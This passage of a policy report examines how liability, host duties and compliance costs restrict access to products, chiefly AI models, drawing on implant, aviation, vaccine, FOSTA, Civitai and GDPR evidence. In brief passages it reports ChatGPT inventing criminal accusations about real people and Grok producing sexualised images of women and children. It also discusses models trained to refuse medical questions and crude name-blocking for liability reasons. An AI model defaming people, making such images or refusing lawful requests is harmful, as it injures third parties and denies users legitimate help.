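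Fear of lawsuits among implant makers or patients could also have caused the fall in implant patenting. Comparing American companies with foreign ones helps to separate these explanations, because both sold implants in the same American market and faced the same courts and patients, but foreign companies could more easily buy plastics from suppliers outside the United States. Implant patenting by American companies fell significantly even relative to that of foreign companies. Hospitals also did not perform noticeably fewer implant operations. Patenting of the plastics was unaffected, even at DuPont, so the damage was to the implant makers who bought them.

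The decline affected companies of every size, though it was smallest for the six largest, which could afford to offer suppliers better terms. It also affected the most valuable patents, so the suppliers' exit stopped more than marginal projects.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The Act lets a supplier of raw materials or components ask a court to dismiss it early from an implant case if it took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and its material was not defective. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all five. Within four or five years of the Act, implant patenting by American companies recovered to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence suggestive, because implant makers had also looked for other materials and offered suppliers stronger guarantees.

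They estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. That rough figure leaves out much of the benefit of having fewer failed implants. There is also a reasonable case for letting patients sue DuPont, which supplied the plastic, because Vitek could not pay them. If suppliers had to pay for failures, they would charge more for risky uses, which would stop some companies from building harmful implants. But DuPont did not know enough about implants to charge more for a dangerous one than for a safe one, so it stopped selling to makers of permanent implants altogether, including those whose products worked.

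### Why the implant case resembles a general-purpose model

Galasso and Luo explain the exits with a small model. A supplier sells one material to implant makers and to many other industries, and each extra unit costs nothing to produce. Implant makers value a unit at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at a price *p* a share 1 − *p* of them buy. The supplier expects a legal loss of *l* on each unit they buy. It therefore earns (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*) from them, which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2.

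Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. If liability *l* is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and a quarter of them buy. Once *l* reaches 1, the best price is so high that nobody buys, and the supplier leaves. It loses little by leaving, because its other customers bring in nearly all its revenue. In the real market, implants brought polymer makers about 0.005% as much revenue as other industries did. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times what it had earned from the jaw implants, so no realistic price increase could have covered them.

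A developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position when it sells the same model to a bank, a school and a two-person startup that wants to give medical advice. The startup pays the developer very little, its product could injure people in ways the developer cannot predict, and one serious lawsuit would bankrupt it. The developer's cheapest protection may be to forbid medical uses in its contract or train the model to refuse medical questions. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because startups are important there and the size and likelihood of harm are hard to predict.

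The comparison fits the startup better than it fits a criminal, because Vitek was a legitimate customer whose product failed. DuPont could also identify implant makers and refuse to sell to them, whereas a developer usually cannot identify the fraudsters among its customers.

Some dangerous abilities are also important to an AI company's business. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is usually good at writing software, which many customers pay for. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers and lose little revenue, but an AI company that removed every ability useful to hackers would lose some of its best customers.

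### Small aircraft and childhood vaccines

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft and business jets in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993, according to the aviation news service AIN (2024). Cessna stopped making piston-engine aircraft, and Piper entered bankruptcy. Most people in the industry mainly blamed product liability. Aircraft last for decades, so a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over the crash of a plane it had sold 40 years earlier.

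The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against an aircraft's manufacturer once the aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna had promised to restart piston aircraft production if the law passed, and it kept the promise. The manufacturers' trade association counted just under 500 piston aircraft shipped by its members in 1994 and more than 1,500 a year by the end of the decade, as Warwick reported in Flight International. Cessna's promise is good evidence that liability mattered, because the company gave its reason before the law changed.

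Liability was not the whole explanation. The worst of the fall in output, in the early 1980s, coincided with a deep recession and very high interest rates, and the American economy grew strongly after 1994. GAO, Congress's auditor, confirmed in *General Aviation* (2001) that the decline had reversed after the Act. But FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* reported that GAO also found high prices, weak interest in flying and a falling number of active pilots. Output never again came close to its 1979 level. The aircraft case also resembles AI misuse less than the implant case does, because the aircraft manufacturers were defending their own products.

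Vaccine makers came under similar pressure in the early 1980s, as more parents sued over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, alleging that it caused brain damage. Later research cast serious doubt on most of these claims. The US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the number of suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and that two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, and its production problems in 1984 led to a shortage.

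Insurance was part of the problem. In the 1980s, manufacturers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day-care providers and town governments, found insurance too expensive or could not get it, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families apply first to a government programme that pays for recognised injuries regardless of fault. A tax on each dose funds the programme, and the Act limits lawsuits against manufacturers. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied this scheme together with two other policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold. Because she pooled the three policies, the increase cannot be attributed to the liability protection alone.

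The vaccine was a much larger business for its makers than jaw implants were for DuPont, yet two of those makers stopped selling it. A supplier may therefore abandon even an important product if the potential liability is large enough compared with sales.

### Evidence that liability can increase research

A company that must pay for injuries can profit by inventing a safer product, and some evidence fits that pattern. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more new products at low and moderate levels, and with fewer only at very high levels. For the average company in their sample, liability costs raised research and development spending, relative to the size of the business, by 15%.

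They compared different companies instead of following the same ones through a change in the law. An inventive company may pay more for liability insurance because its products are new, so research could be causing the liability costs. Other evidence is consistent with theirs, however. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that when American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, medical device patenting fell, probably because doctors had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that lawsuits reduced launches of new devices in the affected categories but did not reduce the companies' patenting, and seemed to lead companies to develop safer devices.

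These results are compatible with the implant study. A device maker that faces lawsuits can redesign the device, but DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implant, so its only real choice was whether to sell. Liability is most likely to improve a product when the liable company can make it safer and earns enough from it to justify the work. When the company cannot make the product safer, or the potential loss is enormous, it is more likely to stop selling.

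The developer of a hosted model is more like the device maker, and the developer of an open-weight model is more like DuPont. Even for hosted models, the outcome is hard to predict. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on advanced AI, concludes from earlier research that more liability sometimes does little or nothing to improve product safety.

### Insurers and AI

Insurance lets a company pay a known premium instead of bearing the whole risk itself. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest one removes a general liability policy's cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising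 injury", a category that normally includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 by adding an "absolute" exclusion to policies that protect company directors and professional firms, which applies to both using and developing AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that such exclusions can end cover completely if either is involved, so they can affect a startup that builds models as well as an accountant who uses one.

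Nobody knew in July 2026 how many insurers would adopt the exclusions. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most policies did not mention AI, leaving claims open to dispute. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

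In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that he believes this could hold the technology back. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. The gap in coverage may be temporary. Fenwick compares AI with hacking losses, which insurers first covered by accident, then excluded, and eventually insured under separate policies.

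Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic still released new models on 9 November. Models are its whole business, so unlike DuPont, it cannot stop selling them and rely on other customers.

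An insurance exclusion is evidence that insurers are worried, but not that anyone has lost access to a tool. Evidence of lost access would be a company cancelling a product because it could not get coverage. Small deployers are the most likely to do this, but they rarely announce products they decided not to launch. If developers began to require proof of insurance from business customers, as the plastics suppliers did, the exclusions could quickly cut off small companies' access.

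### Why the cause is hard to establish for AI

There is little direct evidence that liability has led AI companies to withhold models or functions. Some companies have removed functions after legal threats, but usually with more than one plausible reason. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain people's names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a harassment scandal. Blocking a name is a crude restriction because it also affects questions about other people with the same name. The blocks look like a response to legal risk, but OpenAI spoke only in general terms about protecting people's privacy.

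Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after several families had sued it over harm to their children. The company cited press reports and questions from regulators, and senators had just proposed a law to ban such products for minors. The lawsuits probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. This example concerns harm from what a chatbot itself wrote, so it is weak evidence of how suppliers respond to liability for a user's crimes.

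Companies also remove abilities when no law requires it. The Chinese developer Moonshot took material on cyberattacks out of the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It also trained a version without the cuts. The cuts removed some hacking ability, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts and 33.3% for K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

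The comparison shows how much Moonshot cut the model's hacking ability, but not why. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But a week earlier China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. Liability is among the less likely explanations, because American victims would have trouble collecting damages from a company in Beijing. If a developer with little to fear from lawsuits removes an ability, an American company doing the same is not good evidence that lawsuits were the cause.

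Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, restricting access to some of the model's abilities without removing them. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The arrangement began with the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards sent requests on some topics to a weaker model and intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

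The launch came three days before the Commerce Department's order, so the order cannot have caused the split. Liability could still have played a part, because an engineer who fears a cyberattack and a lawyer who fears a lawsuit over one would recommend the same filter, and the company can truthfully give the engineer's reason in public. Such restrictions also need not apply to everyone. With Mythos, Anthropic can check who its customers are and exempt some of them.

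Galasso and Luo could isolate the effect of liability because lawsuits hit one group of suppliers suddenly and foreign companies served as a comparison. FOSTA, a 2018 American law on websites and sex trafficking, made a similarly sudden change for online platforms. For AI developers, the closest equivalent may be the start of the EU's new product liability rules. If developers then withdraw medical or companion chatbots in Europe but keep them elsewhere, liability will be a likely explanation, although researchers would still have to rule out the AI Act and European privacy law. If developers make the same changes worldwide, researchers will have no unaffected market for comparison.

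## What do duties on platforms and hosts do to the models people can get?

Most people who use an open-weight model download it from a host, such as Hugging Face or the image-model site Civitai. Hosts usually did not make the models, but they are easier to identify and fine than anonymous uploaders. Lawmakers who want to stop a harmful use therefore often put a duty on the host, or on the platform where the results appear.

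### Why an intermediary removes more than the law requires

Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when a company suppresses other people's speech, some of it lawful, to avoid liability for what they say. People who can be sued for speaking hold back a little, but Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that an intermediary, a company that only carries the speech, holds back more. Someone who posts a warning about a dishonest employer may want revenge, a reputation or a hearing. The site gets none of these, and deleting one post hardly changes its advertising revenue. It also doesn't know whether the warning is true, has little time to find out, and must pay its lawyers even if it is sued and wins.

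A host saves money by deleting an item whenever *pL* is greater than *b*, where *b* is what the host gains by leaving the item up, *p* is the chance of a claim, and *L* is what the claim would cost. To use invented figures, if a host earns $2 from a model and a claim would cost $20,000, the host will delete the model once the chance of a claim passes 1 in 10,000. The model's maker, who would pay $500 to keep it online, would accept the same risk up to 1 in 40. The host therefore deletes every model whose risk falls between those two limits, though at least 39 in 40 of them would never lead to a claim.

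Lawmakers can limit a host's duty to items that someone has complained about, but the host can still save money by deleting those items without checking the complaints. Wu cites a study in which more than 30% of copyright takedown notices raised substantive legal questions about their claims.

Wu does not think intermediaries should always be immune. He would hold a company liable as a speaker when it speaks for itself, because it then has a speaker's incentives. He also sees no collateral censorship where a duty makes sense only for the intermediary, as when an internet provider breaks a promise to scan its customers' email for viruses. Other scholars accept that intermediaries will delete too much but think the benefit to victims is worth it.

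A model host has a harder job than a message board operator, who can at least read the disputed post. The pictures a model produces depend on what users ask for, so the host mostly has to judge the model by its name, tags and sample images.

### What FOSTA closed

Researchers have measured the effects of one such duty, in a 2018 American law, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Its supporters were angry mainly about Backpage, a classified advertising site. Nearly three-quarters of the public's reports of child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children concerned Backpage, and Senate investigators concluded that the company knowingly facilitated the trafficking. Victims and their families sued, but the courts consistently ruled that section 230, the federal protection for online platforms, shielded the company, as Zeng, Smith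 and Danaher recount in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*.

FOSTA removed Section 230 protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, a method senators later copied in the EARN IT bills. The law also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the prostitution involves five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards the site's contribution to trafficking.

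Craigslist, another classified site, closed its American personals section on 23 March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill and before the president signed it. Owners of such sites could face prison for misuse by third parties (Fortune, 2018), and Craigslist said it could not take that risk "without jeopardizing all our other services" (KQED). Advertisements for paid sex had far outnumbered genuine personals, so supporters of the law had some reason to be pleased. But Craigslist did not try to separate the two, so people looking for a date also lost the section.

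The Department of Justice seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law, so prosecutors evidently did not need FOSTA to close it. By March 2021 they had brought only one case under the new crime FOSTA created, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), partly because older laws on racketeering and money laundering worked well. No victim had won damages under the new provision. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law's practical effects were much greater than its legal ones.

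Some of those effects made policing harder. GAO found that many sites moved abroad, buyers and sellers scattered across other services, and investigators had more trouble gathering evidence. It could not separate FOSTA's effects from those of the Backpage seizure because the two happened so close together.

Zeng, Smith and Danaher studied both closures together by comparing cities that had used Backpage and the Craigslist personals heavily with cities that had used them little. They found no effect on trafficking reports, prostitution arrests, rapes or murders of women. Within a month, the remaining sites had gained nearly as many advertisements and visitors as the two had lost. The method would miss a change that affected every city equally. In *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, a critique of the Act, law professor Goldman (2022) adds that the study leaves out male sex workers,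 many lesser harms and the effect on speech.

Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street, and reported that the closures had hurt those who worked online. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers, almost 80% of whom said they had lost accounts. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey like this, so that figure may be too high.

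The best evidence in FOSTA's favour comes from an unpublished draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?* On sites where buyers review sex workers, prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older workers. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer minors were for sale, as Congress intended. This evidence is indirect, because the sites do not let reviewers list anyone as under 18 and the researchers had to guess who might be a minor.

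### Civitai's models of real people

Civitai lets people share image models. Most are adapters, small files that teach a general model such as Stable Diffusion to draw a particular style, character or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that about 15% of Civitai's adapters imitated a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 such models, the great majority of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Some imitated celebrities, and others Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models the paper examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no suggestion that any of them had agreed. Descriptions and tags showed that many were for making sexual pictures.

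A woman cannot sue thousands of strangers who have downloaded a model of her likeness, but a host can delete the model in a minute. This is the main argument for putting a duty on hosts, and the number of downloaders makes it a strong one.

In April 2025, after pressure from its card payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and stopped creators from making money on the likenesses of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Its card processor cut it off anyway, from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person.

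Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) first describes the removal as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says it had to be finished that week. It then says Civitai has to comply with the EU AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed three days earlier.

Neither law required the ban. The American Act concerns intimate pictures, not the models that make them, and it gave platforms a year to prepare. The EU's rules on deepfakes had not yet taken effect, and they require labels. The payment companies were therefore almost certainly the immediate cause, and the laws at most made the companies' demands more pressing.

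A card processor is another intermediary, with even less reason than Civitai to care about any single model and some legal risk of its own. In 2022 a federal judge let a victim's suit proceed against Visa over payments it had handled for Pornhub's owner. Nobody has shown that fear of such suits influenced Civitai's processor, and card companies also avoid adult sites because many customers dispute the charges.

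The ban removed a whole category of models from the site, lawful or not. It also applied to family-friendly pictures, and to fan art of Indiana Jones because Harrison Ford plays him. Civitai kept its general models and its other adapters. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that another host, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

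In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the makers of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time. But it later reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had saved the models before the deadline and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted.

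Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found a similar movement the day after Civitai's April rules, when a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site with no content policy. They identified 23,947 models made for purposes that at least one of seven large hosts prohibits or restricts, and estimated that about 12% remained available after the original host had banned them. The total is a poor measure of abuse, since it includes models of copyrighted cartoon characters and only 935 models of real people. But the study does show that a ban by one host mostly leads people to look for models elsewhere.

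### Civitai leaves Britain

On 24 July 2025 Civitai blocked everyone in the United Kingdom from its whole site. In a notice reproduced in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, the company blamed the Online Safety Act, a British law that requires sites with user content to assess the risks to their users and keep children away from pornography. Civitai said it could not manage this "with a team of our size".

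The notice exaggerated a little. It said the Act requires biometric age checks, but Ofcom, the regulator, also accepts other methods, such as credit card checks. The Act makes only certain managers personally liable, and only in certain cases. Complying still took considerable work, and fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom had good reason to be interested in a site like Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic found that by the end of 2024, 80% of the images people posted there were rated above the mildest level. In October 2025, Ofcom said its enforcement had led some services to improve their safety measures, and that it would keep watching those that had chosen to block British users instead.

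Civitai's withdrawal from the UK is better evidence of a restriction than the ban on content depicting real people. Civitai gave its reason at the time, left just as the child-safety duties described by Kingsley Napley (2025) were taking effect, and stayed open elsewhere. British adults lost access to its entire catalogue, including adapters for watercolour landscapes, although they could still get many models from Hugging Face.

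### The Take It Down Act and "nudify" tools

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, including convincing fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that carry users' content to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Elliston Berry, a Texan who campaigned for the law, was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her, and her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them.

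A host can comply with the Act by deleting harmful images, even if the model that made them stays on the same site. The Act also gives platforms an incentive to delete too much, because a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from suit, while one that wrongly leaves an image up can face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. People can exploit this to get satirical images or news photographs removed, although the Act requires a statement of good faith with each request.

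Other governments have acted against the tools. A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in 2024 under existing laws, including California's unfair competition law, and several of the sites went offline. Britain had already made it a crime to share such pictures or threaten to, and in 2025 it made creating them a crime too. In January 2026, U.K. regulators turned to the tools, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026).

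Closing a site that only undresses people in photos removes a whole tool, but hardly anyone has a lawful use for it. A general image editor that can do the same thing is a harder case. A ban on tools designed for undressing people would not cover the editor, just as California's ban on machines made mainly for printing guns did not cover ordinary 3D printers. If the ban covers any tool capable of undressing people, every open-weight image model is at risk, because its developer cannot stop users from adding an adapter that gives it this ability.

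Users prompted Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce sexualised pictures of women and children, and in January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. People there temporarily lost a general assistant because of one of its functions. X then stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. This restricted lawful use slightly, since an adult can no longer ask it to edit her own photograph to show her in a swimsuit. X could make this narrower change because it controls the model. Indonesia and Malaysia later let Grok return.

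### California's duty on sites that host models

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in what their systems produce, and to offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether a picture came from their system. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extended the law to sites that host generators for download. As enacted, it forbids them from knowingly offering a generator that does not add the required marks, starting on 1 January 2027.

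The duty depends on what a model does, regardless of how anyone uses it, so lawmakers have placed a form of model-based regulation on the host. They argue that marks are of little use if a popular site lets anyone download a generator that doesn't add them. But in many open-weight models, separate code adds the mark after the model has made the picture, and a user can delete that code. A host would have to decide whether a removable mark is good enough.

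The effect on hosted models depends largely on how courts read "required". The Act requires marks only from large developers, so a host could argue that a volunteer's adapter is outside the rule. The word "knowingly" also protects a host that has not checked, which gives it a reason not to look closely. If courts read the duty broadly, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse unmarked models, at least for visitors from California, and whole models would disappear from the site because they lack a label.

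### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI went further than the law in its home state when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s. In October 2025, a month before the change, California had passed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software, remind minors to take breaks, and have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Character.AI could have met those duties without ending open-ended chats for teenagers. Adults kept the chats, and teenagers could still make stories and videos.

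Character.AI's own model wrote the disputed messages, so collateral censorship is a poor description of this case. In Wu's terms, the company was closer to a speaker than a carrier. It also knew far more about the danger than a host knows about any one adapter. Regulators can fairly say that a company unable to make a product safe for children should not offer it to them. But teenagers who used it harmlessly lose access, and adults must prove their age when the company's software mistakes them for minors. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, but by then it faced so many lawsuits that nobody can say how much losing its younger users contributed.

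### Age signals and volunteer Linux projects

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age range to the apps, starting in 2027. Parents enter the age once, and each app can adjust to a child without collecting identity documents.

California's law on protecting children in apps suits Apple and Microsoft, which run their users' accounts, but it suits Linux badly, as Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. Linux is a free operating system that companies, charities and volunteers publish in many versions, some of which have no central accounts. The law also seemed to hold people responsible merely for contributing code to an operating system or app. Open-source groups warned that small projects might have to stop serving users in the states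 concerned. In that case, Californians would have lost access to entire operating systems.

In response to concerns, AB 1856 limits the age-signal duty to complete operating systems and consumer apps, not their components. It also excludes anyone who distributes a system under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. The licence exemption does not depend on the distributor's size or on whether it makes money, unlike the EU's product liability exemption for non-commercial software. A child's Linux laptop will send no age signal, but few children use Linux laptops.

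Hosts of open-weight models might want an exemption on the same terms as volunteer operating systems, but exempting them would leave far more harm unaddressed. Hardly any of the harm that worried California's legislators came from volunteer operating systems, whereas the deepfake adapters on Civitai were models that anyone could download and alter.

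## Do compliance costs decide who can build AI?

Volunteer Linux projects got an exemption from California's age-signal rule. A small company without an exemption has to pay for lawyers, records and staff, and much of that cost is about the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. A conduct rule can therefore limit who builds a product without banning anything, if small builders can't afford to comply.

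### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose a law costs every company it covers $2 million a year, and each company would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit. The cost is 20% of revenue for a company with $10 million in annual revenue and 0.2% for one with $1 billion.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the law | Profit after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | $1 million | −$1 million |
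| $10 million | 20% | $2 million | 0 |
| $50 million | 4% | $10 million | $8 million |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | $200 million | $198 million |

No firm with less than $10 million in sales makes a profit under this law. Most startups begin far below that, so their investors must cover the cost until sales catch up. Some will decline, and the startups they would have funded won't be counted as closures.

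Wu and Liu (2023) did a similar calculation in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* for a startup with $2 million in revenue. Raising its fixed compliance cost from $200,000 to $600,000 cut its operating margin from 13% to −7%. The same increase cut the margin of a company ten times the size from 22% to 20%. Wu and Liu also ran PerceptIn, a maker of self-driving vehicles. For a pilot in a European city, PerceptIn budgeted 20 working days to answer officials' questions but needed 400. On average, it spent $344,000 on compliance for each deployment and about $150,000 on research and development. This is one company's account, and officials have more reason to question a vehicle on a public street than most software.

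Compliance costs can grow with a company's size and still take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites surveys in which the cost of complying with the EU's privacy law typically ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies to $70 million for large ones. Large companies spend more because they have more data to check and more to lose. But $1.7 million would be 17% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in revenue, while $70 million would be 0.35% for one with $20 billion.

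Small firms can also share the work by buying it from a specialist, which Wu and Liu call compliance-as-a-service. If half of the $2 million job is the same for every client and a specialist has 20 clients, each pays $50,000 for that half, plus the specialist's profit. The firm earning $10 million then pays a little over 10% of its revenue instead of 20%. This works best when the law requires the same documents from everyone. It would have helped PerceptIn less, because the city's questions were about PerceptIn's own vehicles.

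The most direct remedy is to exempt small firms, but an exemption can discourage them from growing. If the $2 million duty starts at $10 million of revenue, a firm just below the threshold keeps nearly $2 million in profit. Once it crosses, it needs almost $20 million in revenue to earn the same profit. If the threshold is $500 million, the firm needs only $510 million to recover. A high threshold protects more firms and distorts their growth less, but it also leaves more of them unregulated.

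### What Europe's privacy law did to apps

The best evidence on these costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It is conduct-based because it applies when an organisation collects or uses personal data, whatever software it runs. Companies must have a legal basis for using the data, delete it on request in many cases, and report breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

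Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. The number available fell by about a third during 2018. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, as one would expect if a fixed cost had driven out apps that earned little.

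Janßen and colleagues considered the fall in new apps more serious. After controlling for an app's age, they found that entry fell by 47.2% and the total usage of each new group of apps fell by almost as much. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the failures, and usage would have barely changed. The researchers concluded that the law had prevented future successes too. They estimated that in the long run users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

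*Response*, a critique by Kollnig and Binns (2022) on the University of Oxford's website, offers another explanation for the disappearances. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and it began removing old and low-quality ones. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March 2018, two months before GDPR enforcement began. Apple's App Store, which had always removed outdated apps, had the same number of apps in the second quarter of 2018 as in the first.

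The study has no good control group for separating the GDPR's effects from those of Google's own app removals. Janßen and colleagues compared apps from EU developers with apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Over the following year, 42.1% of the EU apps disappeared, against 37.7% to 50% in the other countries. They took this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, since it covers anyone who handles EU residents' data. The similar rates are at least as consistent with Google clearing out its store worldwide. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was also removing apps with poor privacy practices.

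The evidence on new apps is stronger, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clear-out cannot have been the cause. In the researchers' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably kept some apps from being built, but it forced out fewer than a third of the apps on the Play Store.

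### Website suppliers and startup investors

Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018, connecting as if from France so that the GDPR applied. One week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep large vendors, and vendor concentration rose by 17%.

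Their measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, and ranges from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. It rose from about 146 to 171, which is still very low. Google and Facebook caused the increase, while concentration among the other vendors fell slightly. But the measure counts links between websites and vendors, not money, and those two companies together took 56% of the world's spending on digital advertising.

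Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors. Websites still used 6% fewer of them, and concentration was still 6.3% higher. The researchers attribute part of the rebound to the industry's growth. Weak enforcement probably contributed too, because regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020.

Small vendors mostly lost customers rather than going bankrupt within a week, so a fixed cost does not explain this result well. A website owner who shares visitors' data with a vendor takes on some legal risk, and may feel safer with a well-known one. Small vendors can therefore lose business even if they can afford to comply. Exempting them might make this worse, since customers could trust an exempt vendor less.

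Investors also became more cautious. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After enforcement of the GDPR began, monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), an announcement from INFORMS, which published the study. The fall was about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

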